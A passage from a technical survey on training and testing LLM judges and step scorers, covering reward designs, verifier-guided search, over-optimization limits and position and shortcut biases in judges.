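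The rewards tested in *MENLO* are relevant to anyone training a judge on graded labels, such as LMCA's. The simplest reward gave 1 point for each exact rating, and Qwen3-4B trained with it produced orderings that were 58.3% accurate. Adding half a point for a rating one step away cut this accuracy to 51.5%, perhaps because safe middle ratings then received high rewards and produced ties. Adding a bonus for the right order instead of the half point raised accuracy to 60.5%. With both additions, the judge reached 60.0% and gave the most accurate individual ratings.

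### Repeated fine-tuning on the judge's own correct judgments

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation and can be unstable, so Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, used a simpler training method at a much larger scale. They trained their judges, called FARE, on 2.5 million examples of five tasks, including pairwise comparison, finding wrong steps, and checking an answer against a reference.

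FARE trains a judge in batches. The judge writes four judgments of each example, and the system keeps one correct judgment at random or discards the example if all four are wrong. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the kept judgments then produces the judge for the next batch. Within each batch, examples on which all four judgments were correct come first and the hardest come last. This ordering made a large difference to how well the judge found wrong steps, but almost none to pairwise comparison.

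On JudgeBench, the 8-billion-parameter FARE scored 55.7%, compared with 42.0% for the small J1. The 20-billion-parameter FARE scored 64.3%, compared with 60.0% for the 70-billion-parameter J1. Most of FARE's lead comes from better starting models.

| Judge | JudgeBench before training | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1 8B | 32.3% | 42.0% | 9.7 |
| J1 70B | 48.6% | 60.0% | 11.4 |
| FARE 8B | 48.3% | 55.7% | 7.4 |
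| FARE 20B | 59.4% | 64.3% | 4.9 |

J1 gained more from 22,000 pairs than FARE did from over a hundred times as many examples, though J1 started from a weaker model, which had more room to improve. FARE's larger gains were in finding errors. Its 20-billion-parameter model's score on ProcessBench rose from 73.9 to 84.4, close to the 84.6 that Xu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.

Ye and colleagues found that imitating correct judgments added less than two points to Con-J's score. FARE shows that imitation can do better when the judge keeps writing new judgments and has enough varied data. But a judge trained by imitation still never learns from wrong judgments, and a test on judges that run code suggests that this makes them somewhat worse.

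### Judges that run code

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, gave judges a Python interpreter. One test prompt asks for a letter to a friend, all in capitals, with at least 40 uses of the letter O. An ordinary Qwen3-8B judge tried to count without code, found 23 in one answer and 20 in the other, and rejected both answers. The trained judge, TIR-Judge, used a few lines of code to count 58 and 60, and to find that the second answer contained lower-case letters.

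GenPRM's judge learned to write programs by imitation. TIR-Judge learns by reinforcement when to write them. Its reward is

*R* = *R*_correct × (0.1 + 0.9 · *F*)

where *F* is 1 if the output follows the format and the code runs without errors in at most three attempts. A right verdict with broken code therefore earns only 0.1, and a wrong verdict earns nothing. On questions of safety and general helpfulness, the judge gets full reward only if it runs no code at all.

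After a first round of reinforcement learning, the system samples four judgments for each prompt and keeps one that is correct and free of errors, preferring short judgments that run code only a few times. It fine-tunes the original model on the kept judgments and then applies reinforcement learning again. Xu and colleagues used about 26,000 ranked examples.

Without training, access to the interpreter barely improved accuracy. Qwen3-8B scored 65.5% on PPE Correctness without code and 65.7% with it, but 75.7% after training. A version that first imitated 10,000 judgments from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reached only 73.0%. Accuracy rose by 22 points on instructions that a program can check and 14 on MATH, but only about one on GPQA's science questions.

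A control judge trained on the same data without code was worse on reasoning and instructions and slightly better on chat and safety. Another version, trained only by fine-tuning on its own correct judgments, much as FARE is, improved far less than the versions trained with reinforcement learning.

### Small judges for choosing code

*JURIST* trains judges to pick a working program from several candidates, without running them. The judge compares candidates in pairs and selects the one with the most wins. The table shows how often the selected program passed all its tests on 131 recent programming problems, 61 of them hard. The GRPO figures are averages over ten runs of the judge, and the others come from one run each.

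| Training | Judge's parameters | All problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 76.0% | 54.9% |
| DPO | 14 billion | 81.7% | 65.6% |
| ORPO | 14 billion | 81.7% | 65.6% |
| KTO | 14 billion | 83.2% | 67.2% |
| GRPO | 1.7 billion | 83.4% | 69.0% |
| Perfect judge | – | 87.0% | 75.4% |

A judge one eighth the size, trained online with GRPO, did at least as well as the larger judge trained with DPO. The comparison shows that a very small judge can be good enough, but it doesn't establish that GRPO is the better method, because the small judge comes from a newer model family and the results differ by only about two problems out of 131.

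The project's main addition is weighting the training data. Old problems are plentiful but easier than the ones the judge will face, so the project uses a small set of newer, harder problems to determine how much each group of old ones counts. A group gains weight when learning from it also lowers the judge's loss on the newer set. This raised accuracy on hard problems from 69.0% to 71.6%, while adding the newer problems to the training data instead lowered it to 67.7%.

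In its best-known run, the weighted judge matched Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on hard problems at 73.8%, and cost $0.23 instead of $106.48. The small judge's ten-run average of 71.6% is a fairer figure. Even so, the saving is large for a system that has to call its judge thousands of times.

### The Bradley–Terry objection

Reinforcement learning on verdicts throws away information. A direct scorer trained with the Bradley–Terry loss learns from how far apart its two scores are, while a GRPO judge learns only whether it won. Feng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Weighted Reinforcement Learning for Generative Preference Modeling*, a paper from Meta, argue that this is why judges trained by reinforcement learning often trail a plain Bradley–Terry model. They trained several kinds of judge on the same pairs. These are the accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B:

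| Method | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Following instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry scorer | 67.4% | 63.4% | 80.4% |
| GRPO, pairwise | 65.3% | 53.4% | 50.2% |
| GRPO, pointwise | 58.7% | 50.0% | 58.4% |
| Dual-weighted reinforcement learning | 72.2% | 65.2% | 84.2% |

The GRPO results are suspiciously bad. The pairwise judge did no better than chance at mathematics, although J1, which used the same method and Llama model, got 70.0% on the MATH part of PPE Correctness. Feng and colleagues gave their judges no supervised training before reinforcement learning, and they reported any score below 50% as 50%, so some of these judges may have failed to produce a readable verdict.

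To rule this out, they tested RM-R1, a published judge that had received such practice, and it scored only 55.0% in mathematics. Yet the same 7-billion-parameter judge scored 74.5% on the MATH part of PPE Correctness in Xu and colleagues' tests of TIR-Judge. The two tests use different pairs, but a gap this large suggests that something in the set-up lowered the GRPO judges' scores.

Better evidence supports a weaker form of the objection, which is that written reasoning and reinforcement learning don't guarantee a better judge. DeepSeek trained a Bradley–Terry scorer and a generative judge, both with 27 billion parameters, on 237,000 preference pairs each. On PPE Correctness, the scorer reached 66.7% and the generative judge 59.8%, according to figures Whitehouse and colleagues collected for comparison with J1. On RewardBench, the generative judge led by about four points. A team should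 therefore always train a Bradley–Terry scorer on its own pairs as a baseline.

Meta's reply combines the two approaches. The judge writes a critique of one answer, and the system then asks whether the answer is good and reads the probability of "Yes", as GenRM does. It averages this probability over four critiques for each answer. If the averages are *p*⁺ for the better answer and *p*⁻ for the worse one, the judge's probability of ranking them correctly is

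*p*⁺ / (*p*⁺ + *p*⁻)

Training raises this probability directly, and the gradient of its logarithm contains two weights. The first is *p*⁻ / (*p*⁺ + *p*⁻), the probability that the judge gives to the wrong order, as in ordinary Bradley–Terry training. The second is each critique's share of the total "Yes" probability for its answer.

Suppose four critiques of the better answer lead to "Yes" probabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.5, and those for the worse answer average 0.3. The pair gets a weight of 0.3/(0.5 + 0.3), or 0.375. The four critiques' shares of their total probability are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Subtracting the average share of 0.25 leaves +0.15, +0.05, −0.05 and −0.15, so training makes the first two critiques more likely and the last two less likely. The signs are reversed for the worse answer. A separate update adjusts the "Yes" probabilities, so the judge keeps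 learning even when all its critiques lead to the same score.

Dual-weighted training beat the Bradley–Terry scorer in all 12 combinations of model and task, by 1.3 to 9.1 points. Without the first weight, the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model in mathematics fell from 81.6% to 62.1%. Giving a Bradley–Terry scorer critiques from the untrained model raised its accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%, so most of the benefit came from training the critiques. The gains are useful, but the judge must write several hundred tokens for each score, and nobody has shown that larger models gain as much.

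### Checking the faults that a judge reports

All these methods base the reward on the verdict or score, so a judge can earn it while inventing errors. This matters most for mathematical proofs, where a wrong criticism can lead the author to try to repair a valid step. Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek addressed this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) by training a second model to check the judge's criticisms.

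Their judge reads a proof, describes any problems and gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one that is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Mathematical experts scored a set of model-written proofs on the same scale. If the expert's score is *s* and the judge's is *s*′, the judge earns

*R*_score = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

when its output follows the required format. It gets half the reward for being one level away. No pairs are necessary, and neither is an answer key.

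A judge could still give a flawed proof the right score and blame a step that was fine. The experts therefore also rated the judge's written analyses, and these ratings trained the second model, which DeepSeek calls a meta-verifier. It reads the problem, the proof and the analysis, and decides whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. The judge's reward then becomes

*R* = *R*_score × *R*_meta

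so a correct score supported by an invented fault earns little or nothing.

With this reward, the average quality of the judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The gain is somewhat circular because the meta-verifier measured that quality, and the judge had been trained to earn high scores from it. Still, the approach relies on the sensible assumption that checking whether one named fault is real is easier than searching a whole proof for faults.

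DeepSeek later used the two models together to label new proofs. The judge analysed each proof many times, and a reported fault counted only if most of the meta-verifier's checks confirmed it. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced the human experts.

The same design could work for philosophical argument, and part of the data already exists. LMCA contains criticisms with expert ratings of their quality, which a meta-verifier needs. A model trained on those ratings could mark down a judge that claims to find an "ought" in the first premise of the argument about Aunt Dahlia, even if the judge's overall verdict were right.

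## Using a step scorer to steer reasoning as it is written

If a model makes the same early mistake in every solution, even a perfect judge of finished solutions has no good one to choose. Steering tries to prevent this by using a step scorer to choose among possible next steps while the model is still writing.

### The rule for weighting a step

The idea comes from work on controlling style. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) steered a language model toward text with a chosen property, such as formality, without retraining the model. They trained a small classifier to read the beginning of a text and predict whether the finished text would have the property. At each step, they multiplied the model's probability for each candidate next token by the classifier's prediction for the text with that token added, then rescaled the results to sum to 1. To save computation, they did this only for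 the 200 most likely tokens.

In one test, the models had to complete couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets with the right metre, rhyme and sentence ending. The guided model succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and 0% for the original. Because the classifier predicts whether the finished line will meet these requirements, it can favour a word that doesn't rhyme but leaves room for one that does, such as "pretty" in a line that ended with "pretty clear" to rhyme with "fear".

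In *GRACE*, Khalifa and colleagues adapted this method to reasoning, with two changes. They scored whole steps, because a single token is rarely correct or incorrect on its own. They also trained the scorer to judge whether a step is correct given the steps before it, whereas the classifier in *FUDGE* predicts how the finished text will turn out.

Suppose a model has to write the next step *s* of a solution to problem *q*, after the correct steps *r*. The aim is to sample from the steps that the model would write, given that the step is correct. Bayes' rule gives

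*p*(*s* | *q*, *r*, correct) = *p*(*s* | *q*, *r*) · *p*(correct | *q*, *r*, *s*) / *p*(correct | *q*, *r*)

The denominator is the same for every candidate step, so it doesn't affect the choice. Each step's weight is therefore its probability under the model times its estimated chance of being correct. A step with a probability of 0.30 and a 10% chance of being correct gets a weight of 0.03. A step with a probability of 0.05 and a 90% chance of being correct gets 0.045, so the method chooses it.

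GRACE's scorer returns a number *D*, and the method treats exp(*D*) as proportional to the chance that the step is correct. Taking logarithms turns the product into the sum log *p* + *D*. Khalifa and colleagues then added a setting, *β*, to control how much the scorer counts:

score = (1 − *β*) · log *p*(*s* | *q*, *r*) + *β* · *D*(*q*, *r*, *s*)

For example, step A might have a log *p* of −2 and a *D* of −1, while step B has a log *p* of −6 and a *D* of 3.

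| *β* | Step A | Step B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 | −6.0 | A |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | Tie |
| 0.6 | −1.4 | −0.6 | B |

At 0.5 the two terms have equal weight, as in the derivation. The model assigns A about 55 times the probability of B, and the scorer's higher score for B exactly cancels that advantage.

These values of *D* are illustrative, because GRACE's scorer keeps *D* between −1 and 1. If A had the lowest possible score and B the highest, B would be chosen only if *β* were above two thirds. Khalifa and colleagues set *β* between 0.5 and 0.8, depending on the task. Accuracy on held-out problems rose as *β* increased from 0, but fell again when the model's own probabilities had too little weight.

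At each step, the model samples 10 or 20 candidates and GRACE keeps the one with the highest score. This departs from the derivation, in which a step is sampled in proportion to its weight. It also counts the model's probabilities twice, since likely steps are more likely to be among the candidates.

### Training the scorer without step labels

GRACE needs a reference solution for each training problem but no human labels on steps. Khalifa and colleagues first sampled solutions from a model and kept only those with a wrong final answer, which must contain at least one mistake. This gave them roughly 100,000 wrong solutions per task. They also tried planting errors in reference solutions, as TraceLift-Groups later did, but this didn't help. The planted errors were too easy to detect and didn't resemble the mistakes models make.

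They then aligned each wrong solution with the reference, using a method that biologists developed for comparing genetic sequences. It finds the pairing of steps with the lowest total cost, where pairing two steps costs less the more similar their wording is. The algorithm goes through the result in order and handles three cases:

- If the solution lacks a reference step, the reference step joins the list of correct steps so far.
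- If the solution has an extra step, the algorithm labels it wrong and pairs it with the next reference step as the right choice.
- If two steps match up, the algorithm compares the values after their equals signs. If the values agree, the sampled step joins the correct steps. If they differ, the algorithm labels the sampled step wrong, pairs it with the reference step and stops.

Stopping at the first mismatch keeps the earlier steps in every training example correct, so the scorer never has to judge a step that builds on a known error.

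The alignment fails when a solution takes a valid route that differs from the reference. In the pencil problem, the reference multiplies 6 by 8 to get 48 and then subtracts 5. Another solution might start by counting all five broken pencils as if they were in one box, which leaves 8 − 5 = 3 usable pencils in that box. It then miscalculates the other five boxes as 5 × 8 = 45 and gives 48 as the answer. If the alignment matches the two opening steps, it compares 3 with 48, labels a valid step wrong and stops before the real mistake.

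Khalifa and colleagues discarded solutions that differed too much from the reference, which should remove some of these errors but also leaves the scorer with fewer examples of alternative solutions. They built GRACE partly because fine-tuned models assign too little probability to correct solutions unlike the reference, and this labelling can give the scorer the same bias. On the other hand, labelling extra steps as wrong discourages padding, which a scorer that checks only for errors would accept.

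Each training example contains a right next step *s*⁺ and a wrong one *s*⁻ after the same correct steps. The scorer learns from a max-margin loss:

loss = max(0, *ζ* − [*D*(*s*⁺) − *D*(*s*⁻)])

The max-margin loss uses a margin *ζ* of 1. If the scorer gives the right step 0.6 and the wrong one 0.1, the gap is 0.5 and the loss is 0.5. If it gives them 0.8 and −0.4, the gap exceeds the margin and the loss is zero. The Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap widens. The two losses worked about equally well on held-out GSM8K problems, where guidance gave an accuracy of 38.2% with max-margin and 37.6% with Bradley–Terry.

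A scorer trained to label single steps as correct or incorrect reached only 16.8%. Khalifa and colleagues take this as evidence that the scorer needs to learn from contrasting pairs. But they used the classifier's probability as *D*, while the derivation calls for its logarithm. The scores of steps with a 50% and a 1% chance of being correct then differ by 0.49 instead of 3.9, so the classifier had much less influence than it should have.

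### What GRACE achieved

Khalifa and colleagues tested GRACE with FLAN-T5-Large, a fine-tuned model with under a billion parameters, and with LLaMA models given only a few worked examples in the prompt. The scorer had about 340 million parameters, a twentieth as many as the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. SVAMP and MultiArith are sets of elementary word problems.

| Method | FLAN-T5, GSM8K | LLaMA 7B, GSM8K | LLaMA 7B, SVAMP | LLaMA 7B, MultiArith |
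|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution, most likely tokens | 26.9% | 12.9% | 32.8% | 54.0% |
| Judge of finished solutions | 20.5% | 9.6% | 26.1% | 46.4% |
| Majority voting | 33.3% | 20.7% | 52.4% | 78.9% |
| GRACE | 34.3% | 16.2% | 49.7% | 84.9% |
| GRACE with majority voting | 36.3% | 30.9% | 55.6% | 94.6% |

GRACE always beat a single unguided solution, but with LLaMA it trailed majority voting by 4.5 points on GSM8K and also trailed it on SVAMP. This may be because the scorers for those two tasks were trained on FLAN-T5's mistakes, to save the time needed to sample from LLaMA. On MultiArith, where the scorer was trained on LLaMA's own mistakes, GRACE beat majority voting by six points.

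Combining GRACE with voting gave the best result in every column, including a gain of more than ten points over ordinary voting for LLaMA on GSM8K. However, it also used more compute. With ten candidates for each step, a guided solution requires generating about ten times as much text as an ordinary one, so a vote among 20 guided solutions takes at least as much compute as a vote among 200 ordinary ones.

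The table is also weak evidence of how steering compares with a good judge of finished solutions. The judge in the table was trained on data that counted flawed solutions with right answers as correct, and it chose worse answers than the model gave without any judge. Cobbe and colleagues, among others, had much better results with judges of this kind.

Guidance can't help when all the candidates are bad. On a test of tracking three shuffled objects, where guessing gives 33.3%, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 29.8% with voting and 34.4% with GRACE and voting. The scorer also has to suit the task. On MultiArith, accuracy was about 7% lower in relative terms with a scorer trained on GSM8K than with one trained on MultiArith itself, and 26.6% lower with one trained on the 432 simpler SVAMP problems.

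Khalifa and colleagues tested whether GRACE improved the steps as well as the answers, using 200 GSM8K questions that the model answered correctly both with and without it. A human annotator found a major mistake in 9% of the unguided solutions and 5% of the guided ones. A second annotator had agreed almost perfectly on a sample (kappa 0.93). The difference is eight solutions out of 200, so chance could explain much of it. Evaluation with GPT-3.5 on a somewhat larger set showed a smaller drop, from 7.0% to 5.2%.

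### Why more search can make answers worse

Later systems mostly use process reward models trained on human labels or repeated completions, and they develop several partial solutions in parallel. In step-level beam search, the model extends each partial solution in several ways, and the search keeps the few extensions that the scorer rates highest. ThinkPRM, a generative judge that Khalifa and colleagues developed two years after GRACE, can also guide this kind of search, but it must write out its checks at every stage.

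More search doesn't reliably give better answers. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that guided search started ahead of plain repeated sampling but lost its lead by the time the sample count reached about 16. The problem was worse on hard questions and on questions unlike the scorer's training data, where guidance would be most useful.

The explanation lies in picking the highest of many noisy scores. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, consider *n* candidates, of which one is correct. The correct one is better by an amount Δ, and every score has random noise with a standard deviation of *σ*. The luckiest of the *n* − 1 wrong candidates gains about *σ*√(2 ln(*n* − 1)) from noise alone. Search is safe as long as this is less than Δ, so the largest safe number of candidates is

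*n* = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2*σ*²)

The limit is between two and three candidates when the quality gap equals the noise, eight when the gap is twice the noise, and 91 when it is three times the noise. A modest improvement in the scorer allows search over many more candidates. The limit is conservative because beam search keeps several candidates, and more than one of them may be correct.

Dalal and colleagues tested beam search on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. When each model used its own confidence in the text as the score, beam search never helped, and two models lost about four and five points at the widest setting. With a trained step scorer, all three models improved, by 3.4 to 8.9 points. The researchers stopped at a width of four partial solutions because one run on one subject already took about a week on a powerful graphics processor.

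In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) add that the risk builds up over a long solution. If each selection has a 2% chance of discarding every partial solution that could still succeed, the chance rises to 33% over 20 selections. A judge of finished solutions makes only one selection. In their experiments, beam search with a small step scorer did worse than best-of-N with the same scorer in nine of 16 settings and tied in two.

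Their remedy is to avoid keeping partial solutions that resemble one another, since the scorer probably makes the same error on all of them. The search maximises the total score minus a penalty. For two partial solutions with a similarity of *K*, the penalty is proportional to √(2 + 2*K*), which is 2 if they are identical and 1.41 if they are unrelated. On MATH-500, with 16 partial solutions, this raised the accuracy of a small Qwen model from 72.4% under ordinary beam search to 76.8%, and added less than 1% to the running time. Best-of-N reached 75.2%, so most of the gain came from closing the gap between ordinary beam search and best-of-N.

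### Correct steps that lead nowhere

A step can be correct without bringing the solution any closer. Restating the problem is an example, and a scorer that checks only for correctness will rate it highly. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, show that the ideal weight for a step has three factors:

weight = (probability under the model) × (chance that the step is correct) × (chance that the rest will succeed)

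GRACE combines the model's probability for a step with a score for the step's correctness, while FUDGE combines the model's probability with a prediction about the finished text. Fadeeva and colleagues use all three factors, with one scorer for correctness and another trained on repeated completions to predict success.

They also select steps at random, weighted by score, instead of picking the best candidate. The model proposes one step at a time, and the system accepts it with a probability equal to the product of the two scorers' estimates. A step with a 90% chance of being correct and a 50% chance of leading to success is accepted 45% of the time. If the system rejects five proposals in a row, it draws one of them at random, favouring those with higher scores. The model's own probability for a step affects only how often it proposes that step. Raising the scorers' product to a higher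 power *α* makes the system stricter. The system writes five solutions this way and takes a majority vote.

The table gives results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with 7-billion-parameter scorers. Accuracy is the average over five tests covering mathematics, science, common sense and logic. Computation is an estimate for one MATH problem.

| Method | Accuracy | Computation (trillion operations) |
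|---|---|---|
| One solution | 47.9% | 2 |
| Majority voting, 25 solutions | 56.2% | 45 |
| Weighted voting, 25 solutions | 59.4% | 253 |
| Beam search, correctness only | 46.0% | 339 |
| Beam search, future success only | 58.7% | 211 |
| All three factors, *α* = 10 | 63.1% | 290 |

Beam search guided by correctness alone did worse on average than writing one solution, and used about 160 times as much compute. It raised accuracy on MATH from 70.6% to 77.4%, but lowered accuracy on science questions from 56.0% to 44.8%, probably because the scorer was trained only on mathematics.

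How the system uses the scores seems to matter more than having both scorers. With random acceptance, scoring only correctness reached 61.8% and scoring only future success reached 62.4%, both close to the full method. Giving beam search both scores raised its result only to 53.6%.

### A reward learned from expert solutions

Alignment with a reference solution gives labels for individual steps. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning a Dense Reasoning Reward Model from Expert Demonstration*, use example solutions without labelling any steps. They train a discriminator to tell expert solutions from those of the model being trained, while that model learns to produce solutions that the discriminator takes for expert ones. If the discriminator gives a token a probability *D* of coming from an expert, the token's reward is

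*r* = log *D* − log(1 − *D*)

A probability of 0.5 gives a reward of 0, and 0.9 gives 2.2. The reward is dense, meaning that every token receives one, instead of the solution receiving a single reward at the end. For whole solutions, a perfect discriminator would make this reward equal log *p*(expert) − log *p*(model), which is high for text that experts write more often than the model does.

The discriminator can mistake an expert style for correct reasoning. On GSM8K, the reward's correlation with correctness was only about 0.3 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, although its correlation with formatting was even lower. Adding examples with flipped signs and altered numbers to the training data helped the reward separate right answers from wrong ones more clearly, because those examples look expert but are wrong.

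Fanconi and colleagues used the reward to train models and to rank 16 finished solutions. Ranking helped with Llama models but made no significant difference with Qwen models, which were already strong on this test. In individual solutions, the reward often turned sharply negative at the first wrong step, as steering would need it to. The researchers left steering for future work, so it is not yet known whether the reward is accurate enough to guide each step.

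### Replacing the scorer with a larger model

Chegini and Feizi (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers*, steer a small model without training a scorer at all. The small model samples several continuations, or chunks, of the same fixed length, usually 20 tokens. A larger model then computes how likely it would have been to write each chunk. If ℓ is the average log-probability per token, the two versions of the score are

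likelihood-guided score = ℓ(large model)

contrastive score = ℓ(large model) − ℓ(small model)

The method adds the highest-scoring chunk to the solution. The contrastive score has the same form as the ideal expert reward, with the larger model in place of the experts. It outperformed the likelihood-guided score by two to three points on average. This makes sense because the candidates already come from the small model, so the score doesn't need to count that model's probabilities again.

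Larger models give higher average probabilities to longer steps, so comparing natural steps would favour long ones regardless of quality. Chunks of equal length remove this bias, though they may end in the middle of a sentence or a calculation.

The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as the scorer. The results use 32 candidates or solutions. The trained step scorer has 72 billion parameters. Minerva Math is a set of university-level problems.

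| Method | GSM8K | MATH | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, one solution | 55.6% | 52.8% | 19.1% |
| Majority voting | 79.7% | 63.0% | 26.1% |
| Best-of-N by the larger model's likelihood | 80.7% | 52.6% | 21.3% |
| Guidance by a trained step scorer | 92.3% | 69.8% | 32.4% |
| Guidance by the contrastive score | 92.5% | 68.8% | 39.0% |
| Larger model, one solution | 94.8% | 78.0% | 50.0% |

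A general model's likelihoods can replace a trained step scorer in mathematics with little or no loss of accuracy. This mostly holds for a stronger generator. When a 72-billion-parameter model guided a 7-billion-parameter one, the contrastive score averaged 63.7% over five tests, compared with 65.2% for the trained scorer and 60.1% for voting. Chegini and Feizi tested only mathematics and only pairs of models from the same family.

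Chunk guidance also kept solutions short. With eight candidates, they averaged 173 tokens on GSM8K, compared with 311 under the trained scorer.

The same likelihoods worked poorly for choosing among finished solutions, especially on MATH. Chegini and Feizi attribute this to timing, because the small model has already made its mistakes by the time the larger model scores the solution. But finished solutions also vary in length, so the bias towards long text may contribute.

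Results from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K are better evidence that timing matters. When the model wrote eight unguided solutions to each problem, at least one was right for 70.5% of the problems, so no judge choosing among them could have scored higher. A single guided solution, with eight candidates per chunk, was right for 71.3%. The margin is tiny, but the guided model must have solved some problems that all eight unguided solutions got wrong.

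The practical case is weaker, because the larger model did better than the guided small model on all three tests in the table when it answered the questions itself. On GSM8K, it reached 94.8% accuracy and needed 164 tokens for its own solution. When it guided the small model with eight candidates per chunk, it had to read about 1,400 tokens, and accuracy was 85.7%. A model can read many tokens in parallel, so this needn't take longer, but it uses more computation in total. The method avoids training a scorer, but a team that can run the larger model will often do better to let it write the answer.

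### Costs and errors compared with judging finished answers

Sampling ten candidates for every step requires generating about as much text as writing ten whole solutions, but it produces only one solution, so there is nothing to vote on. Whole solutions are also faster to produce, because a system can write them all in parallel and score them at the end. A guided system has to stop after every step and wait for the scorer.

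Scoring each token separately is even slower. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, measured an average of 19.4 seconds per text on a summarisation task when the scorer ran once for every candidate token. They cut this to 2.99 seconds with a scorer that rates every possible next token in one run.

Even without steering, scoring solutions can take more computation than writing them. In the tests by Fadeeva and colleagues, weighted voting took nearly six times as much computation as ordinary voting on the same number of solutions, because the scorers were much larger than the model. The small model could have written about 160 solutions for an ordinary vote with the computation that their full method used. They didn't test a vote that large, so it is uncertain whether steering beats ordinary voting when both use the same amount of computation.

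Scoring reasoning as it is written is also harder than scoring a finished answer, because the point of a step may not be clear until later. Rashid and colleagues warn that a scorer trained only on whole texts can give arbitrary scores to partial ones.

A scorer that predicts future success has a different weakness, which is that its predictions depend on the model that will finish the text. Suppose one opening leads to endings worth 6 and −6 equally often, and another always leads to an ending worth 4. The first averages 0, so the scorer prefers the second, even though the first can lead to the best ending. That is sensible if the model will write only one ending, but a mistake if a search could find the ending worth 6.

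These problems would be harder to solve for philosophical arguments. Two sound critiques of the same position may have no steps in common, so aligning a critique with a reference would mislabel many valid steps. A judge trained on LMCA has been trained only on complete critiques, so it may underrate an opening that grants the opponent's strongest point before the reply is written. For now, it would be safer to let the model finish several critiques and have the judge choose among them.

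## Checking for bias and shortcuts

A judge may agree with expert labels because it has learned to assess reasoning, or because it has learned to detect a feature that often accompanies good reasoning, such as a certain length or tone. Accuracy can't distinguish these two cases if the feature also predicts quality in the test set. To find out what a verdict depends on, developers change only one feature of the input and check whether the verdict changes.

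### Separating bias from chance

Some judges change their verdicts even when they receive the same prompt twice. To measure the effect of answer order, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) therefore takes the share of verdicts that change when two answers are swapped and subtracts the share that change on a plain repeat. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 15% of its verdicts after a swap and 9% on a repeat, so order accounts for about 6 points. Jev, a cheaper judge that writes no text, changed 10% after a swap and 2% on a repeat, so order accounts for about 8 points. Jev is slightly more biased by order, even though it changed fewer verdicts after the swap.

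They tested 15 judges on pairs of answers to general questions and to mathematics and science problems. Two date from 2024 and five are ordinary language models from 2026. The other eight, including Jev, are "typed decision models", which return a probability for each answer in one pass, much as a direct scorer does. The table shows how many verdicts per 100 changed, beyond the number expected by chance. In the last row the verdict should change, so the figures there show how many flaws the judges missed.

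| Change to the input | GPT-4o (2024) | Five 2026 language models | Eight one-pass judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the answers | 21 | 1–6 | 8–24 |
| Rewrite an answer in an emotional tone | 30 | 29–38 | 24–39 |
| Pad the worse answer | 2 | 0–3 | 0–10 |
| Pad the better answer | 4 | 10–19 | 2–14 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 3 | 1–6 | 3–27 |
| Break the better answer's reasoning | 1 | 2–10 | 1–12 |

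The result of a bias test can depend on which answer the tester alters. When Lukassen and colleagues added an invented citation to the worse answer, the typical one-pass judge's accuracy rose from 66% to 81%, but when they added one to the better answer, it fell to 41%. The judges were marking down whichever answer had the citation, and altering only the worse answer would have made this look like good judgment. A judge may be right to distrust an invented source, but it shouldn't choose the better answer on that basis alone.

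### Position

The 2026 language models in the table showed little position bias when the answers were swapped, but they were tested on general questions, and other recent tests found much larger effects. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping two summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts across four judges, though these figures are not corrected for chance. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found the least position bias in frontier and reasoning models and the most in small, cheap ones.

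A high enough reversal rate rules out ordinary noise. Suppose a judge has a stable preference and picks the answer it prefers with probability *p* each time. Its two verdicts will disagree with probability

2*p*(1 − *p*)

which is never more than 50%. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that Google's Gemma 2 models reversed 78.8% of their verdicts, so they must have been following position. A judge that ignored the content and picked the first answer 88% of the time would produce about that figure.

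Judges' choices depend more on the order of the answers as the task gets harder. *J4R* compared 11 judges on three benchmarks, which cover helpfulness, long answers and summaries, and on JudgeBench, which tests reasoning. Consistency, the share of pairs on which a judge picks the same answer in both orders, fell as difficulty rose and was lowest on reasoning. *J4R* attributes this to guessing. A judge that can't tell which argument is sound has little besides position to base its choice on, so developers should run the swap test on problems as hard as the ones the judge will face.

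Judges are usually trained against position bias by including every pair twice, once in each order, but training then treats the two orders as unrelated examples. *J4R* changes GRPO so that both orders belong to one group. The judge writes 16 judgments for each order, and each judgment's advantage is the sum of two parts. One part compares its reward with the rewards of all 32 judgments, and the other compares it with the rewards of the 16 for the same order.

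Suppose the judge is right in 12 of 16 judgments when the better answer comes first, and in 4 of 16 when it comes second. Each right judgment scores 1 and each wrong one scores 0.

| Judgment | Against all 32 | Against the same order | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer first, right | +1.00 | +0.58 | +1.58 |
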